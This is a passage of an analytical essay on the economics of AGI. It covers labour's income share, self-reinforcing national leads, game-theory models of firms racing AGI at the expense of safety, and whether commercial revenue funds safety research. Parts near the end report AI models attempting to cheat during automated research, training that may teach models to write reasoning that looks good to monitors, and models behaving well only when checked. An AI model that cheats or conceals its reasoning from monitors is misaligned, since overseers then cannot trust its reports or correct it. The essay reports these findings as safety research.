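They then argue that inequality would keep growing. Suppose capital earns 30% a year, and one of two equally rich families reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests half. The first family's wealth grows by 27% a year and the second's by 15%, so after 20 years the first is seven times as rich as the second. At today's more typical return of 5%, the same habits would make it only 1.5 times as rich. Even with 30% returns, the second family ends up about 16 times richer than it started, so extreme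 inequality doesn't have to mean poverty for families with capital, but people who start with nothing to invest would be in real trouble.

Large investors can also buy into young companies that most people can't. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small investors have been able to buy Anthropic's stock since its public share sale in November 2026, but its private backers had already received the gains from its earlier growth. People who held shares in Amazon or Google received part of those gains indirectly.

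Albrecht, an economist, replied that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under narrow conditions. Either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must accumulate faster than labour forever. Capital can keep accumulating that fast only if new capital always earns enough to cover its depreciation and persuade people to keep saving. Rapid progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% annual return, new equipment must always earn at least 33% a year, however much of it already exists. Any lasting shortage, such as a shortage of land, could stop the accumulation.

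This is a good objection to the claim that owners will eventually get everything, but it is much less reassuring for workers, because Albrecht accepts that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% before levelling off. At 80%, workers would be left with 20% of output, which is just enough for them to break even if output triples but not if it only doubles. For most people, how quickly output grows while the labour share is falling matters more than the disagreement about the very long run.

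### Market power and capital ownership

Owners can gain from AGI because developers have market power or because a few people own most of the capital. Korinek and Stiglitz separate these two channels: innovators may earn rents, which competition policy can reduce, and new technology also changes wages and the returns on capital throughout the economy. Income shifts towards owners even without market power in Restrepo's model and in the basic version of Moll and colleagues' model.

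In the earlier example of a country with an income of 300, workers earn 30. The other 270 might consist of 30 in rent for AI developers and 240 in normal returns on capital. If competition removed all the rent through lower prices, the remaining 270 of income would buy what 300 used to buy, and workers' 30 would be worth about 33. That 11% gain would still leave them well below the 60 they earned before AGI. Competition alone could make up the whole loss only if rent were half of the country's income.

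Most of the benefit of lower prices would go to the owners of capital, since they do most of the spending. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly argue that low-skilled workers may gain more from programmes that governments fund by taxing rent than from lower prices. Fiercer competition could also push down the wages of people who still do the same work as AI.

Market power could still matter a great deal in other ways, since a company that controlled an essential AI system could cut off a business or even a country. Carvalho thinks AI could give a few companies this kind of power if it remains expensive to build and hard to copy. That danger recedes if rivals can catch up cheaply, but he argues there is still a danger that owners with capable AI and robots might not need other people to work and fight for them, as owners always have.

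### Whether voters could take a share

Governments could respond by taxing capital or giving everyone a stake in it. Trammell and Patel think democracies could redistribute more easily than today in some respects, because they would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. But capital can move abroad, and it would move more easily if factories didn't need local workers.

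One principled argument for redistribution doesn't depend on disliking inequality. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured themselves against AI lowering their wages. The winners would then owe the losers compensation under a contract. In practice, nobody could buy such a policy, partly because insurers can't write a contract about a technology no one has yet imagined.

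It is harder to explain why owners would agree to share the benefits. Workers won many of their political rights while employers and armies depended on them, but a strike can't threaten a company with no employees. Carvalho fears that elites would have no reason to support a basic income and might undo public education and other reforms. He presents this as an extreme scenario rather than a forecast.

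Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they can cause damage, not only because the economy needs them. This is true, but it is an unsettling basis for a tax system. A more practical hope is that voters act while they still have leverage. At the start of the transition, governments would still control the courts and tax authorities, and most voters would still have jobs.

### Leads that last between countries

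Even generous redistribution within the US would do little for people in countries that own few chips or AI companies. Poor countries have often grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end if machines can replace the workers. Owning natural resources would help some countries, but only around 5% of global income comes from them.

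In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would become permanent. A country or bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps reinforcing itself and its rivals have no realistic policy that would restore the balance in time. Sytsma models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's methods and builds its own industry.

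When hardware is plentiful and technological leads would otherwise fade, the gap keeps growing if

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which leads in technology and use would fade on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both leads fade at 20% a year. The follower never catches up because βρ (0.81) is greater than λ₁λ₂ (0.04). In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both leads fade at 25% a year. The gap closes because βρ (0.005) is less than λ₁λ₂ (0.0625). Open-weight models would probably help followers by making technological leads fade faster.

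Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values, and the two economies converged in only about a fifth of them. The leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long its head start was and how quickly investment responded. In the other runs where the gap grew, the leader was about 30% richer on average.

These percentages depend on which values Sytsma chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. In 96% of the cases with a 100-fold gap, a technological lead directly helped the leader advance faster, as it might if AI automated AI research. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so roughly five in eight runs assumed it was positive. The simulations are better evidence about which mechanisms matter than about how likely a permanent lead is. They suggest that self-improving AI is by far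 the fastest route to a permanent lead, but that reinvesting profits in hardware can occasionally be enough.

The timing of a response matters too. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader is five times richer. When AI was improving itself, even the strongest version prevented only 12% of the 100-fold gaps. The policy worked much better against leads built on investment and wide use. All of these results assume that AGI can fully replace human labour and that whoever builds it can deploy it reliably and keep it under control.

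## The case that competition makes developers less careful

If a developer built AGI and lost control of it, its rivals would suffer as much as anyone. This gives every developer a reason to be careful. The argument that competition weakens that reason is easiest to follow in a simple model of a race.

### A race between n firms

Suppose n firms are trying to build AGI first. Each has one unit of effort and puts a share s into speed and 1 − s into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms, and the winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − s. A firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if it loses or causes a disaster.

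If the other firms' speeds add up to S, a firm that chooses s can expect

s(1 − s) / (s + S)

Going faster makes the firm more likely to win but makes its win less likely to be safe. At the best speed these effects cancel out, which happens where

(1 − 2s)(s + S) = s(1 − s)

The firms are identical, so they all settle on the same speed and S = (n − 1)s. Putting this into the equation and dividing by s leaves n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s, which gives

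s = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

At this speed, s, no firm can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is also s, which is 1/3 with two firms and 4/9 with five, and approaches 1/2 as more firms join.

Every firm would prefer a slower race. If two firms cut their speed to 0.1, each still wins half the time, and its expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.45. But if one then raises its speed to 0.2, it wins two races in three, so its expected payoff rises to 0.53 and its rival's falls to 0.30.

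This result depends on several assumptions:

- Losers get nothing. If a loser got half the value of a rival's safe win, perhaps by copying it, the risk would be 20% with two firms and 29% with five.
- Speed and safety use the same effort. A firm that could pay for safety in some other way wouldn't have to slow down for it.
- Safety doesn't help a firm win, as it might if customers paid extra for it.
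- Each firm chooses once and can't respond to its rivals.
- Nobody minds waiting. A single firm would therefore go as slowly as possible and take almost no risk, whereas a real monopolist would be in some hurry to earn money.

### Who pays for a disaster

So far, a disaster is no worse for a firm than losing. Suppose instead that it costs every firm L, whichever of them causes it. The equilibrium becomes

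s = (n − 1) / (n − 1 + n(1 + L))

If L = 1, a disaster is as bad for each firm as winning is good. The risk of a disaster then falls from 33% to 20% with two firms and from 44% to 29% with five, which is still high for something that would hurt everyone.

This is because a firm's choice also harms other people, an effect economists call an externality. The winner takes the whole prize but shares the harm from a disaster with everyone else. With five firms, each one considers only its own loss of 1, although together they lose 5. The billions of people outside the race could lose far more than that, and their losses don't affect s.

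### *Racing to the Precipice*

The formal argument goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. Teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

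If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk, while a greater role for skill lowers it. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
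| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a good reason to cut corners on safety, and a team that knows it is weak may take risks. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity between teams at e = 0.5 and the importance of skill at μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

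### The University of Chicago model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a similar trade-off to study industry structure. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

Their main result is that fragmentation, which means dividing the same total resources among more firms, moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In the simple race, this happens because a firm benefits from its own safety work only if it wins, and a firm with many rivals seldom wins. Extra speed, however, mostly takes wins away from those rivals.

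Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from someone achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. In the simple race with L = 1, that number is three. A firm's expected payoff is 0.20 with two firms, zero with three and −0.09 with four. All four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out would still face a 25% risk of disaster from the other three, with no chance of the prize. Its expected payoff would be −0.25, so it stays in. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

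Competitive pressure could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. So a developer that keeps racing may still be sincere about the danger.

The effect of resources is less intuitive. Giving every firm more always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives changes sign at the critical number. Adding time to the simple race produces the same pattern. Suppose that firms discount the future at 10% a year and that a firm working only on speed would need five years on average. If L = 1, doubling every firm's resources changes the risk as follows:

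| Firms | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 27.8% |

With two firms, AGI is beneficial on average, and firms hurry partly because they want it sooner. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, which weakens this reason to hurry and lets firms put more into safety. With five firms, AGI is harmful on average, so firms hold back a little to postpone it. Extra resources make it harder to postpone, so they concentrate on winning instead.

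These changes are small, but their direction matters for policies such as limits on computing power. A limit would provide more time in either case, but with only a few firms it could also leave each with less room for safety. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list several policies that can help in some circumstances: consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

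A commitment device is anything that binds a firm to a slower pace, and it works because rivals respond. In the two-firm race with L = 0, suppose one firm binds itself to a speed of 0.28 instead of 0.33. Its rival then does best to slow slightly, to 0.32, and the risk falls from 33% to 30%. Both firms gain, but the rival gains more than eight times as much as the firm that committed, so each would rather the other went first.

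### One firm's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much faster competition makes firms go. He modelled the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least

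N × r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

| Three labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
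|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. He chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Gan also left customers' payments out of the labs' payoffs, so he understates what delay would cost them. A rule that allowed only 12 months of delay would lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

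Comparing one lab slowing down with all of them slowing down is more useful than these totals. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves.

Safety requirements that don't limit speed also achieve less than hoped. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs would put all the rest into research, and the risk would be 54%. Gan makes this criticism of the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

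Safety doesn't always have to come at the expense of speed, though. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considered shifting computing power from serving customers to safety research. This cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability, a result within one percentage point of that from the best rule he tested that also slowed research. But a lab that did this alone would have less to sell than its rivals, so competition for customers could discourage the shift even if the race for AGI did not.

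### Whether rivals would stop if they could watch one another

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied when it is enough for firms to be willing to stop if their rivals do. In their model, two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on whichever firm's technology is more advanced. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

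The second case isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing regardless of what the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also makes this argument. An agreement to stop can therefore hold without punishment if each side wants to keep it and can see that the other is keeping it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither will go beyond a certain limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop as well. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race on without stopping, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be reckless.

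This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because they meant information about a rival's capabilities, which can tempt a team to cut corners. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. An inspection system might be able to show that a rival has stopped without revealing much about its capabilities. Faster detection can still backfire when trust is only moderate, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

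*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 4% if they kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 6% a year. Even then, each firm might be tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low enough and that racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. Between those levels, either racing or keeping pace can be an equilibrium. Hidden progress makes keeping pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

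Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe firms that race even when they expect AGI to harm them, while Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that stop if the danger is great enough. The two accounts differ mainly in whether a firm can see what its rivals are doing and respond in time. The size of the prize also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off, because the winner would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

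There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

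Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher when the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker. The analysis of opponents' moves was exploratory. The experiment shows how rivalry can spread, but it doesn't test the externality, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

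### How much being first is worth

Competition does much less harm if coming second is almost as good as winning. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a test for a race between two developers. Suppose a small cut in safety lowers a developer's chance of success by 1%, in relative terms, and raises its chance of winning by 2%. The cut benefits the developer only if it would lose more than half (1%/2%) of the value when its rival wins.

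Writers for Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, that knowledge leaks quickly to competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that could keep a first mover ahead. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman also expects being first to matter only in some areas. In Gan's model, halving the contest's sensitivity to speed lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%.

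The optimistic case about prices also bears on safety, because the fast copying that keeps profits low gives developers less reason to rush. But self-improving AI could make an early lead last, and even a mistaken belief that it will do so could start a race.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competing firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience. They find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

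### Whether racing is peculiar to capitalism

These models don't assume that developers have shareholders, and the prize could be military power, scientific glory or the chance to decide how AGI is used. The Soviet Union had no private companies competing for capital, but it raced to build nuclear weapons, ran a huge biological weapons programme and had serious accidents with both nuclear and biological technology.

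States could also race to AGI. RAND modelled a race between countries and concluded that incentives will probably keep favouring faster development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Others doubt that racing would serve a country's interests. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives.

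Capitalism still makes some difference, because markets can produce more competitors, with more money, than a planned economy would. Investors can put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI because they expect to own the results, whereas an official who approved the same spending would gain little personally. A government also has to consider stability and public support, and mass unemployment would threaten both.

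But profit may not drive the people in charge. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, says that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. He takes this from a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose. Armstrong and colleagues would call this enmity. A nonprofit can have as much of it as a company, so capping investors' returns would do little to reduce it.

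### Liability and reputation

Courts and customers can punish a careless firm, which changes the calculation. Suppose that only the firm that causes a disaster pays a penalty of F. The simple race then gives

s = (n − 1) / [(2n − 1)(1 + F)]

With a penalty of F = 1, the risk is 17% with two firms and 22% with five. With a shared loss of the same size, it is 20% and 29%. The penalty reduces the risk more because a firm can avoid the penalty, but not a shared loss, by letting a rival win.

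*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to spend considerable amounts on preventing many types of accident, partly because safer AI is often a better product. But it also argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks. A firm can't pay out more than it owns, so a $10 trillion penalty deters a $1 trillion company no more than a $1 trillion penalty does. A sufficiently bad disaster might also leave no court to impose a penalty.

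*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, if it is designed to make unsafe deployment more expensive up front. Governments might do this by requiring developers to buy insurance or set money aside before they release a powerful model, though someone would still have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened.

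### The dangers of a single developer

If more firms mean more risk, merging them all into one might reduce it, but whoever controlled that developer would have enormous power. *Should there be just one western AGI project* lists less access to advanced AI for the rest of the world and closer integration with the US government among the likely effects. It also discusses whether China would speed up in response, which would replace a race between companies with a race between countries. The effect on security against theft is unclear.

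A single seller would also charge more. In the earlier pricing example, a second seller cut the price of a task from $6 to $1.71, and five would cut it to $1.20. In the simple race, a second firm raises the risk from almost nothing to 33%, and five firms raise it to 44%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that no number of firms gives both low prices and low risk. Cowen would accept the risk. He hopes that the leading companies will roughly tie and the market will stay highly competitive.

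A limit on the pace of development that applied to every developer could weaken the race while preserving price competition. It would have to cover foreign developers too, or at least those close to the frontier. It would also require rivals to agree to hold back a product, and competition regulators are usually suspicious of such agreements. Gan suggests that regulators distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices and output. That distinction may be hard to draw in practice, because companies that jointly delay a better model also protect the sales of their existing ones.

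## The case that commercial success pays for safety

The race models mostly assume that safety work slows a company down and brings in no money. People who defend a commercial approach to AI safety dispute this. They make four claims, each of which could be true without the others: revenue pays for safety research and the computing power it uses, this research requires access to the most capable models, customers will pay for reliable and secure AI, and a careful company that succeeds changes how its rivals behave.

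Anthropic has made this case most fully. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that staying at the frontier lets it provide benefits it couldn't otherwise, though it doesn't want to keep that position at all costs. It also expects this argument to matter more if the risks from its models rise. That is a little worrying, because the company would rely more on the benefits of continuing as its reasons to stop grew stronger.

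### Money for safety research

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used a modest amount of computing power for an experiment in which nine AI agents looked for ways to have a weak AI model supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 1 would mean that the stronger model did as well as one trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

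Money can buy safety research, but a university could also afford this kind. It couldn't afford to build Claude, but it can pay to use Claude like any other customer. Revenue probably matters more for work on a developer's own models, such as retraining them, testing them before release and protecting them from theft.

It is harder to say how much of its revenue a developer spends this way. Anthropic says that hundreds of its people work to safeguard against AI's risks, but that number doesn't show what share of the company's staff, budget or computing power goes to safety. The share matters as well as the total. If a company spends 5% of its research budget on safety and the budget grows from $10 billion to $50 billion, safety spending rises from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while other research spending rises from $9.5 billion to $47.5 billion. If more capable models are much harder to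 make safe, the company could be further behind on safety than when it started.

Comparing developers is also difficult because they can count safety work in different ways. Training a model not to flatter its users, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. At Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, a count of safety staff could include everyone or no one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety.

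Revenue also pays for faster AI development. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for using huge amounts of computing power to accelerate its own AI research. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that this is ordinary business. That seems a fair description of a frontier developer, but it means extra revenue doesn't automatically improve the balance between safety and speed.

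### Why safety researchers might need frontier models

In its February report, Anthropic argued that researchers must not only find good safety techniques but also make them cheap and practical enough for a competitive company to use, and that outside such a company they "would simply be theorizing" about how to do this. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is of little use if it is too slow or keeps refusing to help ordinary biologists. A company learns about these problems by running the filter on real customers' requests.

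An August 2026 study helps clarify which research needs this access. Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, which are model behaviors that developers don't want, such as deception and sycophancy. Working on one failure at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it and tested the result. Anthropic rejected methods that made the model less capable, and had a second AI check each method before Claude ran it.

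Claude made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to devise their own methods. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the six people who worked on that problem. But Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude also had an advantage because it could learn from more than 150 attempts in a single run, whereas the people couldn't revise their submissions. Still, Anthropic found that giving Claude human ideas as a starting point didn't improve its results.

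Most of this didn't require a frontier developer. The deception experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small model that anyone can download, and Anthropic has published the software that ran the research. But the most relevant test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to fix it. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders could have run this test only if Anthropic had given them the unfinished model.

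These are good results on narrow problems. Anthropic studied failures that existing tests can measure and didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of roughly 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

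Even if safety research needs frontier models, that doesn't mean safety researchers have to own the company that builds them. A developer can give independent researchers access, as Anthropic has begun to do. Building these models faster may also leave less time to study those that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, as Anthropic acknowledges in its February report.

### Why the risk has been low so far

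METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has assessed what this work has achieved. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models' misalignment causing a catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

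Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

This counts against the claim that safety funding is already protecting the world from catastrophe. It doesn't show that the funding was wasted, because even excellent safeguards can't prevent a catastrophe that a model is unable to cause. But developers are working hard to remove the limits that METR found reassuring. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own argument is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger.

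In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating AI research was low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A large safety budget hasn't prevented some basic mistakes either. Mowshowitz describes several that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. For almost a year, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't cover 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people who gave feedback on its models through outside vendors. Anthropic also accidentally rewarded or penalised some models partly for their written reasoning during training, including in about 5% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make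 it harder to monitor.

Neither mistake seems to have been caused by a lack of money. Mowshowitz thinks it is much better that Anthropic published them, and the report overall moderately encouraged him. But he points out that such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time.

### What customers will pay for

Safety doesn't have to be a sacrifice if it helps to sell the product. To see how much this could help, suppose that in the simple race among n firms, buyers reward both speed and safety. A firm that puts a share s of its effort into speed now has a chance of winning proportional to s(1 − s) instead of s. If the same quantity for all its rivals adds up to W, its expected payoff is

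s(1 − s)² / [s(1 − s) + W]

The extra 1 − s is there because a firm still gains only if its win is safe. When identical firms each choose their best speed, they settle where (n − 1)(1 − 2s) = ns, which gives

s = (n − 1) / (3n − 2)

As before, s is also the risk of disaster. The results are noticeably better than in the original race:

| Firms | Buyers reward only speed | Buyers also reward safety |
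|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 5 | 4/9 (44%) | 4/13 (31%) |
| Very many | 1/2 (50%) | 1/3 (33%) |

If buyers cared even more about safety, so that the chance of winning was proportional to s(1 − s)², the risk would fall to 20% with two firms and 24% with five.

However, buyers can reward only the safety they can see. A bank can find out within weeks whether an AI model leaks its data or invents figures, but it has no good way to check whether the model would try to escape its developer's control in some unusual situation. If that happened, the bank would suffer only a tiny part of the harm.

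Customers might even make things worse if they reward the wrong kind of safety. Suppose each firm divides its effort between speed, safety that buyers can see, and protection against catastrophe, which they can't. Its chance of winning is proportional to speed multiplied by visible safety, but its chance of avoiding disaster depends only on the hidden protection. The risk is then

2(n − 1) / (3n − 2)

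This comes to 50% with two firms and 62% with five, both higher than when buyers ignored safety. Visible safety now helps a firm win, so firms shift effort to it from protection against catastrophe.

Some of the safety work that customers pay for also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Good security protects customers' data and makes it harder to steal a dangerous model. Better methods for making a model follow instructions could reduce both ordinary and catastrophic errors. How much commercial success helps prevent catastrophe therefore depends on how much the two kinds of safety overlap, and this overlap may shrink if more capable models learn to behave well only when someone is checking.

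Experts can't assess many of a model's risks either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

Competition makes it harder for developers to share evidence with customers and the public. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a safety-minded company, but the redactions leave customers and the public with less evidence for judging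 the assessment.

Some precautions make a product worse for its buyers. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons among the decisions that cost the company a lot commercially. Protection from engineered pandemics is a public good, so individual customers have little reason to pay for it and may prefer a model that refuses fewer questions.

### The race to the top

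The most ambitious claim is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful too. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In this race, a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and its rivals then adopt them because they would lose something if they didn't. Amodei stresses that the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

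Commercial success can pay for safety techniques that a company then publishes for others to use for free. Anthropic's February report cites as examples Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles, and Petri, a tool for testing how models behave. It describes both as widely used.

A company can also use recruitment to interest other companies in responsible practices. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

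The recruitment story is plausible, since developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't say in the essay which practices spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

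Published techniques may help less than they seem to, because firms can use them to go faster. If someone published a method that halved the danger at any given speed, each firm in the original two-firm race would double the share of effort it puts into speed, from 1/3 to 2/3, and the risk of disaster would still be 33%. A method reduces the risk only if something prevents firms from speeding up enough to cancel it out. If a method cut the danger tenfold, for instance, both firms would put all their effort into speed and be unable to go any faster, so the risk would fall to 10%. Real firms probably wouldn't adjust so precisely, but the example shows why pressure from staff and customers matters as well as better methods.

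### Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk

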